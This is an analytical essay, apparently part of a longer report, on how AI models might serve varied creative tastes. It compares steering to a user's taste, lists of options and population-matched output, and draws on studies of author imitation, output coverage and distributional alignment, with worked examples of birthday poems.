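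The figures of 75.8% and 70% are probably too high. Each test used ten pairs, and the researchers checked the model on those pairs after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. If ten predictors guessed at random and independently, the best of them would score about 74% on average. Successive rounds of training aren't independent, so luck must have added less than that here, but we can't tell from the paper how much less. Logistic regression, a simpler method that didn't involve picking the best round, reached about 62% with 90 choices.

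The survey looks much better when compared with 62%, since OpenAI's o4-mini predicted 61.4% of choices from a reader's survey answers and demographic details. It did equally well with a written profile that another model had derived from 90 choices, but scored only 55% to 56% with five raw examples. The 61.4% may partly reflect general taste, because o4-mini was about as good as the best trained model at predicting which passage the majority preferred, even without any information about the readers. The researchers didn't test how well it predicted individual readers' choices without that information.

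The study is therefore weaker evidence for using readers' choices over their descriptions than it appears from the headline numbers. The descriptions it tested were also fairly vague. "Skilful and rich language: very important" gives a writer almost nothing to work with, while "wry, never sentimental, and she hates being called sweet" would change most lines of a birthday poem. Survey answers that were relevant to the texts could match readers' choices. For example, all nine readers in one cluster liked crime, mystery or thrillers, and they tended to choose passages with suspense.

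### Imitating an author

When the user is a writer, her earlier work is evidence of what she wants. *Whose story is it?* (Ashok Kumar, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer writing habits from the earlier stories of 112 authors, from Reddit users to *New Yorker* contributors. For each story, the model wrote an average story from the same prompt and noted how the author's version differed. One author, for example, told stories through satirical news articles. The model merged these notes into a sheet of up to 40 claims, each with a quotation as evidence. For a new story, it turned the sheet into a description of the author and a list of rules.

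The researchers compared the results with stories written without any information about the author. A second language model preferred the personalised story 78% of the time for fidelity to the author's past style. That figure is flattering, because the judge worked from a summary GPT-4o had made of the same past stories in the same format. Judged against the story the author actually wrote from the prompt, the personalised story won 59% of the time with the model as judge and 56% with human annotators. Stories written with a single earlier story as an example won just 43% of these comparisons. But when the rules came from the author's actual story, the win rate rose to 83%. GPT-4o could evidently follow good rules, and the difficulty was predicting from old stories what an author would do in a new one.

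*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found an even smaller effect with 50 bloggers. The open model Qwen 3 32B wrote posts on topics the bloggers had covered, with or without information about their style. Sawant measured similarity with a program trained to recognise texts by the same author. Posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and posts by different bloggers 0.626. The model's posts scored 0.484 against the target blogger's writing without any information about the blogger, and 0.508 with five writing samples. Even with the samples, the model's posts were less similar to the target's writing than another blogger's posts would be on average.

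A judge based on a language model rated the imitations more highly. It found 54% of a blogger's typical traits in posts written from a style profile, compared with 43% in the blogger's own posts. Sawant's explanation is that the profile and the test both relied on a model to pick out conspicuous traits, so the imitations exaggerated the traits the judge checked for. The study is limited by its old posts, from 1999 to 2004, and by its use of a model much smaller than the leading ones. The low similarity scores may also reflect general differences between human and machine prose rather than a failure to copy one person.

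Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether fine-tuning does better. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed content outline. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

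With prompting alone, the trained writers strongly preferred the human imitations. Their odds of choosing the AI excerpt were 0.16 times their odds of choosing the human one for fidelity to the author's style, and 0.13 times for quality. General readers had no clear preference on style and favoured the AI on quality. Then the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This table gives the estimated chance that a reader would choose the fine-tuned model's excerpt over the human one:

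| Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 80% | 70% |

The prompting and fine-tuning results aren't perfectly comparable, because the two tests used different sets of authors and the fine-tuned excerpts all came from GPT-4o. But the shift is very large, and it fits Sawant's finding that samples in a prompt give a model only limited help with imitation. The models in all three imitation studies were more than a year old by October 2026, so current models may need less help.

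Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, including the cost of generating 100,000 words, and models trained on more text didn't produce better imitations. But the prices in the paper imply that even the author with the lowest fine-tuning cost had nearly 900,000 tokens of training text, so the result doesn't show that a user's folder of short stories would be enough. Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that training a model on an author's books in order to emulate that author should not count as fair use under American copyright law.

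A reader can also like an author without wanting an imitation. Someone who names George Saunders may want a birthday poem with his comic timing but not his theme-park settings.

### A taste the user cannot describe

Some users know what they like only when they see it. The grandchild says "not like that" to a first poem and can't explain why. She can't give a useful instruction, and sample texts help only if she has some. Letting her choose between poems works better. The model could show her the chemist's limerick and the poem about the shopping list, and if she picks the list, the next two poems could both be quiet but differ in rhyme. Three such choices can distinguish at most eight tastes, which is crude but far better than another guess.

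A user's choice among drafts can reveal a preference only if the drafts differ in that respect. If every draft rhymes, her choice can't show that she dislikes rhyme. A varied Overton set is therefore a good way to begin steering.

The evidence that descriptions miss part of a taste is mixed. Spangher and colleagues compared a predictor that learned from the texts with one that used written criteria. When the two disagreed about which story in a group would win, the first was right about 1.5 times as often as the second. For best-of lists compiled by experts, however, the written criteria captured everything the first predictor could predict. A user with a settled, practised taste may be more like an editor than a crowd, so a written description might be enough. This is speculation, since nobody in the study tried to describe a private taste.

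Faithfulness is also hard to test when the user can't describe her taste, because no outsider can read a poem and say whether it fits that taste. The best available test, used in *LiteraryTaste*, is to hide some of her choices and see whether a system can predict them.

### A request for surprise

"Surprise me" describes a relation between a piece and its reader's expectations rather than an attribute of the piece. The same poem can surprise one person and bore another, so a faithful response depends on what this user expects, which the model usually doesn't know.

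Surprise is also hard to specify in advance. Spangher and colleagues had two annotators look for common features in texts that scored highly under the fuller model but not under the written criteria. Many of these texts had a twist or were novel in concept, approach or style. The annotators could usually spot and name these qualities but struggled to describe them further. A rule like "include an unexpected ending" doesn't specify what would be unexpected, and if a model follows it every time, readers will soon expect a twist.

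A model can at least avoid the answers that it gives most often. Models that compare time to a river in four out of five metaphors have an obvious place to start. It also helps to decide what should stay fixed. A user who likes dry humour and asks for a surprise probably still wants dry humour. With that taste held constant, the form can change:

> NOTICE TO OWNERS OF THE 1946 MODEL  
> No fault has been found.  
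> Please continue to use as before  
> and do not attempt to open the back.

This might delight a retired chemist, but it might also fail. A user who asks for surprise has to accept more failures than one who asks for a limerick. If a failed poem takes ten seconds to read, the user loses little time. For a long story, the model could describe three premises first, though this would spoil some of the surprise.

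### When nationality or age is the only clue

A user mentions that she is from Osaka and asks for a haiku about moving house. A model that takes nationality as a guide to taste might write:

> Petals on the step.  
> The cranes have left the old house.  
> I bow to the door.

A model that sticks to the request might write:

> The box marked KITCHEN  
> has a lamp in it, one shoe,  
> and no kettle. Night.

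The first poem is about an idea of Japan and would fit almost any subject. To counter such stereotypes, Sorensen and colleagues suggested that evaluators may sometimes need to consider attributes in combination. *MirrorStories* (2024) combines a name, age, gender, ethnic background and personal interest in its personalised stories, drawing on 123 backgrounds and 124 interests. The interest is probably the most useful of these for a writer, because if a girl likes beekeeping, the model can write about that.

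A real difference between groups is still a poor guide to one person's taste. Suppose 30% of readers in one country love poems about nature, compared with 10% elsewhere. Knowing the country triples the chance that a user loves them, but a model that always wrote nature poems for people from that country would disappoint 70% of them. In a small example from *LiteraryTaste*, two of the reader clusters had five people each, all with graduate degrees, but the two clusters preferred different things.

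Nationality and age settle some practical matters, such as spelling, the name of a school year and which jokes need explaining. "Write a story for a seven-year-old" limits vocabulary and frightening content, and a model should take that age into account. But the user's own age shouldn't decide the subject. A woman of seventy who asks for a love poem hasn't asked for one about being seventy. A reasonable default is to use such details to judge what the reader can understand, and to leave taste open until the user says more.

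### A question or a first draft

A clarifying question costs the user time, and so does a bad draft. Let q be the cost of answering the question, p the chance that a draft written without it will miss, d the cost of reading the failed draft and explaining what is wrong, and r the chance that the answer would have prevented the miss. It is worth asking first if

q < r × p × d.

Suppose half of all unguided drafts miss the user's taste, and a good answer to a clarifying question would prevent 80% of those misses. A failed draft of a four-line poem might waste 30 seconds, so asking would save only 12 seconds on average, and the model should just write the poem. A 2,000-word story takes eight minutes to read, so asking would save more than three minutes on average, and the model should ask.

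The value of r depends on what the question is about. Users can nearly always answer questions of fact, so it would be sensible to ask whether the grandfather is still alive before writing a comic poem about a long marriage. They answer questions of taste less reliably. "What tone would you like?" often gets the reply "something nice", which takes the user's time without helping the model. When a user can't describe the tone she wants, it is better to show her a draft she can react to, or better still, two short drafts in different tones.

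A failed draft also has some value that the formula leaves out, since the user's complaint shows the model what to change. But a draft may also influence a user who had no plan. She might accept the first decent limerick and never consider an unrhymed poem, which a neutral question would have left open.

The balance changes when the user is working on her own project. A novelist who pastes in two chapters and asks for the next scene has already answered most questions of taste. If her sentences run to sixty words and her narrator never explains himself, the new scene should do the same, even if most readers would prefer it shorter and clearer. Questions are worth asking where her material conflicts, for instance if she describes the narrator as cheerful in her notes but writes him as bitter in both chapters. The bare request "write a story" comes with no manuscript to match and no attribute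 a, so steerable pluralism requires only that the response be a story, and the model needs some other basis for choosing which story to write.

### Whether steering narrows what a user meets

One objection to steering is that a model that always follows a user's taste will keep giving her what she already likes. If she asks for wry poems and enjoys them, she gets wry poems for ten years and never sees the poem about a shopping list that she might have loved.

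When a user states her taste in the request itself, steering leaves her in control, so she has little reason to complain that the model writes only to that taste. If she asks for a wry poem, she knows why it is wry and can ask for something else next time.

The reply is weaker when the model relies on a stored profile, because the user may have expressed the preference once, months ago, about a different kind of text. She may not realise that the model could write her other kinds of poem, and it is hard to ask for a kind she has never read. Profiles can also make a taste look stronger than it is. Most of the readers in Chung and colleagues' study had only mild preferences. If a system turns a slight preference for suspense into a standing rule, it narrows a person's reading more than she would herself.

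Developers could reduce this problem by showing users their profiles and letting them switch a profile off for a single request. When a model offers several pieces, it could also include one from outside the profile. Neither measure would be much of a burden for short poems, and a user who dislikes the added piece can ignore it.

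## Distributional pluralism: matching how a population writes or what it likes

A user who types only "write a story" doesn't tell the model what kind of story they like. One remedy is distributional pluralism, in which the model gives each kind of answer as often as a chosen population would. This target is fairly clear in an opinion survey, because the answer a respondent gives is also the one she agrees with. But the poems people write can be quite different from the poems they like.

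### What people write and what they like

Of the 100 grandchildren in the earlier example, 70 wrote a fond rhyme, 25 something comic and 5 an unrhymed poem about a memory. One of the 70 might have written this:

> Happy birthday to our Gran,  
> No one does it like you can.  
> Have a lovely, happy day,  
> Hip hip hip hip hip hooray!

Suppose the same grandchildren then see one good poem of each kind and choose one to send. Perhaps 45 choose the fond rhyme, 30 the comic poem and 25 the memory poem. Both sets of numbers are invented, but a gap like this could arise because people write what they have the time and skill to write, and the verse above takes little of either. Many people who couldn't write the poem about the shopping list might still choose it.

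A model could therefore match the population's writing, producing fond rhymes 70% of the time, or its preferences, producing them 45% of the time. The 2024 definition concerns how likely the population is to provide a response, so taken literally it refers to what people write. A developer who wants to please users probably wants to match their preferences.

Matching preferences also differs from maximising them. A model that always gives the most popular kind of poem would write only fond rhymes, although 55 of the 100 grandchildren prefer something else. The readers in Chung and colleagues' study seldom agreed on which of two passages was better, so preferences for literary writing are probably spread widely.

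Preference shares also have a weakness, because they depend on which options people are given. Wu and Bodhwani point out that survey respondents can't select a view that nobody offers them, and readers likewise can't choose a kind of poem they aren't shown. If a researcher offers two comic poems and one of each other kind, comedy may also gain votes just because more of the options are comic.

Neither count captures one reason people like a clumsy rhyme, which is who wrote it. A grandmother may treasure "hip hip hip hip hip hooray" because her grandson made it up himself, and a model that copies the clumsiness can't reproduce that reason.

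### Whose poems and whose taste

Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state separately the objective (what the model should do with disagreement), the human reference (whose judgments define success) and the evidence that would show success. For a grandmother's birthday poem, the human reference could be the people who write such poems, the grandmothers who read them, or the people who ask a chatbot for one.

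The available evidence differs for each group. Researchers can find writers' poems online, though people who post their poems may write differently from those who don't. To learn which poems grandmothers prefer, researchers would have to ask them to compare poems in a study. The people who ask a chatbot have mostly decided against writing the poem themselves, so nobody knows what they would have written. A company's logs may show which drafts they copied, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that engagement isn't necessarily endorsement. For example, someone may copy the first poem only because they are short of time.

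For an ordinary request, the preferences of people who make similar requests seem the most relevant, since the user is one of them. When the user wants the text to look like something a person wrote, it is better to match how writers write.

Matching a broad population overall can also hide large errors within its groups. Wu and Bodhwani show this with an invented survey question, and their numbers can be applied to poems. Suppose children and adults write equal numbers of birthday poems, and 80% of the children's poems rhyme but only 20% of the adults' do. A model that rhymes 20% of the time when it writes as a child and 80% when it writes as an adult gets both groups badly wrong, but half of its poems rhyme overall, as in the population.

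### Coverage and proportion

A model covers a kind of poem if it produces that kind at all. To match a population, it must also produce each kind at the right rate. Two common measures of the mismatch are total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P gives the population's shares and Q the model's, total variation is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

which is the share of responses that would have to change kind for the two to agree. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both sets of shares with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

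JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y) / M(y)).

A term counts as zero when the share in front of the logarithm is zero. With logarithms to base 2, the result ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares that do not overlap. The Jensen–Shannon distance mentioned earlier is the square root of this result.

Suppose one model never writes the memory poem and gives 75% fond rhymes and 25% comic poems. Averaging its shares with the grandchildren's gives 0.725 for fond rhymes, 0.25 for comic poems and 0.025 for the memory poem. The comic poems contribute nothing because both shares are 0.25. The sum for the grandchildren is 0.70 × log₂(0.70/0.725) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.025), or about 0.015. The sum for the model is 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.725), or about 0.037. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.026. The table compares this model with two others.

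| Model | Fond rhyme | Comic | Memory | Kinds covered | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory poems | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2 of 3 | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3 of 3 | 0.37 | 0.137 |
| Only fond rhymes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 of 3 | 0.30 | 0.169 |

The model that never writes a memory poem has by far the best match, and the only model that covers all three kinds has a much worse one. A rare kind contributes so little to either measure that a model can omit it with almost no effect on its score. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately for missing answers. The model with equal shares is the worst match by total variation, but the model that writes only fond rhymes is the worst by Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a claim that one model matches people better than another can depend on which measure is used.

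Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee coverage in a small sample. If 5% of the output is poems about memory, about 36% of twenty-poem batches will contain none. To test a model's coverage fairly, researchers need to know how much an equally large sample of people would cover.

### Clichés at their human frequency

The 2024 definition applies to every response, so an exact match would require the model to use each phrase, as well as each kind of poem, as often as the population does. If one grandchild in ten rhymes "dear" with "year", one in ten of the model's poems must too.

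Matching how people write would often improve current models' writing. People presumably put lighthouses in far fewer than half of their stories and open far fewer than one poem in six with "in twilight's hush". An exact match would remove the clichés that models have added but keep the ones people already use.

Clichés that people also write are more of a nuisance coming from a model. A grandchild rhymes "dear" with "year" once, for one grandmother, but a model can repeat the rhyme for many users. A user who asks for help because she can only think of "dear" and "year" gains nothing from a model that offers the same rhyme. Matching preferences helps only if people dislike the cliché, and some people buy greeting cards because they like this kind of verse.

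A designer could also match only how often the population writes each broad kind of poem, and have the model choose phrases by some standard of quality. This avoids the worst repetition, but the model then no longer writes as the population does.

### How much human writing five models reached

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) reports the most detailed test on creative tasks. It compares samples of model outputs with equally large samples of human writing, without first sorting either into categories.

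Their method starts with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They split the human texts at random into a reference set and a held-out set. For each reference text, they measured the distance to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference set, and they took the median of these distances as a radius. Two texts within this radius of each other count as a match. From the matches they calculated two scores:

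coverage = reference texts that match at least one model text / all reference texts

in-boundary rate = model texts that match at least one reference text / all model texts

They illustrate the scores with uses for a rope. Four people suggest "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". The model's first idea matches both lasso answers and its second matches the swing, but none of its ideas matches the belt, so coverage is 3/4. The lash matches no human answer, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

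An earlier version, *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, describes this as treating distributional pluralism as a problem of coverage. Neither score tests whether the proportions are right. If we simplify by counting any two birthday poems of the same kind as a match, the model with equal shares in the table above would have perfect coverage, and the one that writes only fond rhymes would score 0.70, because each of the 70 human rhymes counts separately. Coverage in this sense is closer to an Overton score weighted by popularity, but it shows which human writing a model leaves out.

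Yang and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, people and models listed uses for a rope. In the second, they listed ten nouns as different from one another as possible. The third task was writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words, with human texts from Archive of Our Own. The rope and fan fiction tasks each had 2,000 reference texts, 2,000 held-out texts and 2,000 outputs per model and temperature. The noun task had 500 of each. The five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were two from the Qwen2.5 family, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. The researchers ran each model at temperatures 0.3 and 1.0 and averaged the scores over 50 random splits of the human texts.

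| Score | Uses for a rope | Unrelated nouns | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Coverage, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Coverage, models at both temperatures | 0.352 | 0.386 | 0.467 |
| Coverage, held-out people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| In-boundary rate, models at both temperatures | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.966 |
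| In-boundary rate, held-out people | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

On average, the models' outputs matched a human text slightly more often than other people's texts did, but covered only about half as much as those texts, or less. The most extreme case on the rope task was Qwen2.5 7B at temperature 0.3. 99.6% of its ideas fell inside the boundary, meaning they were the sort of thing people suggest, but its coverage was 9.5% because it kept suggesting the same few things.

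The higher temperature more than doubled coverage on the rope and noun tasks, while the in-boundary rate for rope ideas fell from 0.971 to 0.917. Larger models had no consistent advantage. On fan fiction, the pooled outputs of all five models at both temperatures contained ten times as many texts as the human sample but reached only 78.5% of the human coverage, so the models miss many of the same stories.

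The missing stories are mostly at the edges of the human distribution. The researchers ranked the reference texts from typical to unusual by their distance from other texts and from the centre. In the most unusual 30% of the fan fiction, held-out people covered 62.0% of the texts and the best model run covered 25.6%.

They compared the 1,085 human texts that this run covered with the 915 it missed. Harry Potter characters were named in 89.1% of the covered texts and 59.6% of the missed ones, and known settings in 37.2% and 17.5%. The missed texts had less dialogue and more sentence fragments, and were about twice as likely to include characters from outside the series (19.2% against 9.8%). Romance was equally common in both groups.

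Some of these differences may come from the comparison rather than the models. The models were answering the prompt "Write a Harry Potter fanfiction story in 200 to 250 words", whereas the people had written for fellow fans. A fan who posts a fragment can assume that readers will recognise the characters without their names. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of this mismatch from the models' own habits. This objection applies less to the results for ropes and nouns, since people and models did much the same task.

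The matches are also loose, especially for stories. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of texts without knowing their sources. The nearest model idea was clearly the same use for 77% of covered rope ideas, but the nearest model story clearly shared an event with only 32% of covered stories. Coverage also depends on the radius. With a smaller radius, the models' average coverage of fan fiction fell to 35.5% of the human level, and with a larger one it rose to 70.0%. The models covered less than people did at every radius and with all three embedding models that the researchers tried.

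The study tested no frontier models, and the models it did test are far weaker than the best of 2026. It shows that a model can sound typical and still leave out much of what people write, but it doesn't measure how much the systems most people now use leave out.

### What book reviews add

Yang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt each time, so the models may just have needed different prompts to produce varied output. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) tested this with book reviews, asking some models to write as 300 different personas, and measured coverage and proportion separately. Reviews are opinions, but reviewers choose what to discuss and how to combine it, much as writers do.

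The researchers took 1,500 Goodreads reviews of each of 100 books. They grouped similar sentences into themes, then checked how often each theme appeared in the models' reviews. This table shows the averages for two of the five models. The Jensen–Shannon column shows how much the frequencies of themes in each model's reviews differ from those in the human reviews.

| Model and prompt | Themes covered | Jensen–Shannon score |
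|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 41.4% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, personas | 65.5% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5, personas | 97.9% | 0.12 |

Personas clearly helped both models, though a higher temperature helped the study's two small OLMo models more than personas did. With personas, almost every theme appeared at least once in Gemini's responses, but rare themes still appeared too seldom, so some mismatch remained.

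The results were much worse for whole reviews. Majer and colleagues sorted the reviews into five groups according to the mix of themes in each. The human reviews for a book covered 4.88 of the five groups on average, while Gemini's reviews with personas covered only 1.64, the fewest of any model given personas. Gemini's reviews included nearly all the themes but combined them in much the same way. Five groups are a crude summary of how people write about a book, so the contrast matters more than the exact figures. A model could easily do the same with stories, using every setting, character and theme that people use while still telling one basic story. A test that only counts those elements would miss the problem.

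### Reporting shares and producing them

A model can report how a population's answers divide and still fail to answer in those proportions. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) first told models a biased coin's chance of heads and asked for a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the chances in the prompt. The results were much closer when the models wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

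They then asked five models to represent the answers of particular groups to survey questions. GPT-4's average total variation from the real answers was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.550 when the researchers used its next-token probabilities. Spreading the answers evenly over the options would have scored 0.363. Next-token probabilities determine what separate users get when each asks for one answer, so GPT-4's ordinary sampling matched the population less closely than an even spread would have. Claude 3 Opus did slightly better than GPT-4 when stating percentages (0.226), but scored 0.325 when it wrote answers out. Chance explains part of that, since even 30 random draws from the correct shares have an average error of 0.115.

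For one of the datasets, which measured taste in books, Meister and colleagues showed each of 346 people summaries of 26 well-regarded books, from a total of 235, and asked how likely they were to read them. This is a preference target in the sense above. The models were harder to steer towards a group's tastes in books than towards its answers to political and social questions. They also relied on stereotypes. When asked for Democrats' answers, the models predicted that 25% would be "very likely" to read the book and 13% "very unlikely", but the real figures were 12% and 33%. The error shrank considerably when the prompt included the group's real answers about five similar books.

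The study suggests a way to produce poems in proportion. The model first states the share of each kind, perhaps 70, 25 and 5 percent. A random number generator then picks a kind, and the model writes a poem of that kind. This avoids the faulty sampling, but the proportions can only be as accurate as the stated shares, and even the best model's percentages misplaced more than a fifth of the answers. All five models are now old and the questions were multiple-choice, so the size of the gap for current models writing poems is unknown.

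### When the user wants a population

Some creative requests really are about many people. A novelist who is writing the scene at the birthday party might ask for the verses inside ten cards on the mantelpiece. With the grandchildren as the population, about seven would be fond rhymes and two or three would be jokes:

> Eighty years young and still the best,  
> Now put your feet up and have a rest!

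> Eighty today! Now don't be sad,  
> You're still much younger than Grandad.

> Wishing you joy, wishing you cheer,  
> Wishing you many a happy year.

These poems are poor, but they suit the scene, and the repeated "wishing you" helps make them convincing. Ten cards that differed as much as possible would look like the work of a poetry workshop. A crowd of villagers at a meeting, the letters page of an invented newspaper, or two hundred gravestones in a video game should likewise have mostly common voices and only a few odd ones.

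Simulated readers are another example. A novelist might want to know how a hundred readers would react to her first chapter, including those who would give up on page three. In the ratings that Majer and colleagues collected, human reviewers gave the books 3.52 stars on average, with a standard deviation of 1.30. GPT-4.1 mini with personas averaged 3.48, but its standard deviation was only 0.70. The novelist would get a realistic average but see too few of the readers who loved or hated the chapter.

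Developers also use models to make synthetic data, artificial examples for training or testing other programs. A team testing software that marks school poems needs dull, copied and half-finished poems at realistic rates, because pupils will submit them and the team needs to see how the software handles them. Sorensen and colleagues had similar uses in mind for distributional pluralism, including simulated populations and trial runs of surveys.

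In all these cases the user can name the population, such as the guests at one party or pupils of a certain age. The target is much easier to defend when the user chooses it than when a developer applies it to everyone who asks for a poem.

### Average verse, harmful verse and a quality floor

The obvious objection to matching how people write is that, for everyday requests, the results would be mediocre. Most people write birthday verse rarely and in a hurry, and a user who wants one good poem would get a single random sample of such verse. Training a model to match a population more closely can even damage its writing. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to match people's answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and the model then wrote jokes without punchlines.

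Matching the population also means reproducing the cruel things some people write. If one birthday verse in 200 mocks the grandmother's failing memory, a model that matched that rate would write 5,000 such verses in a million requests. A family that might forgive a cousin for such a verse has no reason to accept it from a company's product.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a window of reasonable answers could limit this harm. For creative work, the quality floor and safety limits from the Overton section can do the same job. If V(x) is the set of pieces that pass, the new target is

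P(y | x) = P_G(y | x) / P_G(V(x) | x) for every y in V(x), and 0 otherwise.

The model leaves out everything that fails and scales up the remaining shares so they add up to 1. Removing one cruel verse in 200 changes the distribution by a total variation distance of only 0.005, which is a very small change to accept for removing harmful content.

A higher floor changes the shares more. Suppose it rejects half of the fond rhymes, a fifth of the comic poems and none of the memory poems. Of every 100 poems, 35 fond rhymes, 20 comic poems and 5 memory poems remain, so the shares become 58%, 33% and 8%. To keep the original 70%, 25% and 5%, the model has to pick the kind first and then write a poem of that kind that passes. The designer has to choose between matching how often people attempt each kind and matching how often their attempts pass, and the formula alone doesn't determine which is better.

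The floor works well against cruelty but only partly against mediocrity, because most of the verse that passes will still be ordinary. A designer who wants better poems has to raise the floor a long way, match what the population likes instead of how it writes, or choose a more skilled population, such as published poets. The party scene, by contrast, needs a low floor that lets the bad rhymes through.

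The floor doesn't produce a neutral population either. Fan fiction writers, Goodreads reviewers and published poets are all particular groups, and the floor adds the taste of whoever sets it. Wu and Bodhwani argue that describing what people believe is separate from deciding how a system should act on it. Similarly, a record of how grandchildren write isn't by itself a reason for a chatbot to write like them. But developers can't avoid the problem by declining to choose a population, because every model already reflects the people whose texts and ratings went into its training. If a developer names the population, users can at least object to it.

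## How the three targets compare for one user and across many users

An invented example makes it possible to compare the three targets directly. Suppose that of the people who ask a model for a grandmother's birthday poem, 50% want a comic rhyme, 30% want free verse and 20% want a haiku, but they don't say so in the request. The model might write any of these:

> At eighty, Gran has taken up the drums.  
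> The neighbours call. She tells them, "Bring your mums."

> You taught me to test the iron  
> with a wet finger.  
> I still do it,  
> and I still hear you say *quick*.

> Eighty, and the cake  
> cools on the sill. She has cut  
> the first slice herself.

A poem is worth 1 to a user if it is the kind she wants and 0 otherwise. The shares and values are only illustrative, and some of the assumptions are too simple, as shown below.

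### What one user gets

A model that always writes the most popular kind of poem satisfies the half of users who want comic rhyme, so it scores 0.50. A distributional model instead picks a kind at random, in proportion to demand. Someone who wants a comic rhyme gets one with probability 0.5, someone who wants free verse with probability 0.3, and someone who wants a haiku with probability 0.2. The average over all users is

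0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

One proportional draw can never beat the favourite kind, whatever the shares are. If pₖ is the share of users who want kind k, and p_max is the largest share, then

Σ pₖ × pₖ ≤ p_max × Σ pₖ = p_max.

Three independent draws do much better, because the user needs only one of them to match:

Σ pₖ × (1 − (1 − pₖ)³) = 0.73.

They still miss 27% of users because the draws often repeat a kind. An Overton list with one poem of each kind matches every user but gives each of them two extra poems to read. If each extra poem lowers the value by c, the list is worth 1 − 2c. Steering is worth s − q, where s is the chance that the model writes the right kind after the user states her taste, and q is the value lost by having to state it. The table uses s = 0.9 and q = 0.05.

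| What the model does | Chance of a match | Value if c = 0.05 | Value if c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the favourite kind | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Makes one proportional draw | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Makes three proportional draws | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Lists one poem of each kind | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Steers to a stated taste | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If a suitable piece is worth ten minutes of the user's time, 0.05 of that value is 30 seconds and 0.25 is two and a half minutes. Thirty seconds is more than enough to read a four-line poem, and a 640-word story takes about two and a half minutes. The list is therefore better for short poems and much worse for stories.

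The list beats steering when 1 − 2c > s − q, which means

c < (1 − s + q) / 2.

With the numbers above, the limit is 0.075. For n kinds, the 2 becomes n − 1, so with twenty kinds the limit would fall to about 0.008, or less than five seconds per extra piece. Bakery names would still fall within that limit, but poems wouldn't.

A shorter list is sometimes better than a complete one. Adding a kind of poem helps the users who want it but lowers the value of the list by c for everyone, so a kind belongs in the list only if its share is larger than c. When c is 0.25, the haiku should be left out, and a list of one comic rhyme and one free-verse poem is worth 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. That is slightly better than the full list but far worse than steering.

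These figures assume the user reads everything. If she stops at the first poem that suits her, and the model puts the most popular kind first, half of users read no extra poem, 30% read one and 20% read two. That averages 0.7 extra poems, and the list then beats steering up to a reading penalty of about 0.21. Pressing a regenerate button until the right kind appears takes longer. With proportional draws, a user who wants a kind with share pₖ needs 1/pₖ draws on average, which comes to three poems when averaged over all users.

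### What two users get

If the model always writes comic rhyme, any two users receive the same kind of poem. Under proportional draws, the chance that they do is 0.38, the same sum of squares as before. The chance is also 0.38 if every user gets the list and keeps the poem they prefer, or if the model steers correctly for every user, because two users then end up with the same kind only when they want the same kind. Poems vary equally between users under all three targets, but with one proportional draw each, 62% of users receive a kind of poem they didn't want.

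Random draws are therefore a wasteful way to produce variety between users when the model can find out what they want, but often it can't. Suppose half of the users state their taste and get what they want, while the rest say nothing and get a comic rhyme. Comic rhymes then make up 75% of the poems, free verse 15% and haiku 10%, and the chance that two users receive the same kind rises to about 0.60. Random draws add variety among the users who say nothing, which steering can't do.

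*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that in conversation, responses should vary between users but stay consistent with each user's established preferences. Steering can do both. Independent draws can vary responses between users, but they can't keep them consistent for one user, who may get a haiku on Monday and something very different on Tuesday.

Two users who want the same kind of poem may still receive the same poem. If the model can produce only one poem of each kind, the chance that two users picked at random receive the same poem is 0.38. With m equally likely poems of each kind, it falls to 0.38/m. Current models seem to have a small effective m for some requests. Among the responses Schaeffer and colleagues studied that offered a single metaphor for time, 85.1% used a river, so two picked at random would both use a river about 72% of the time.

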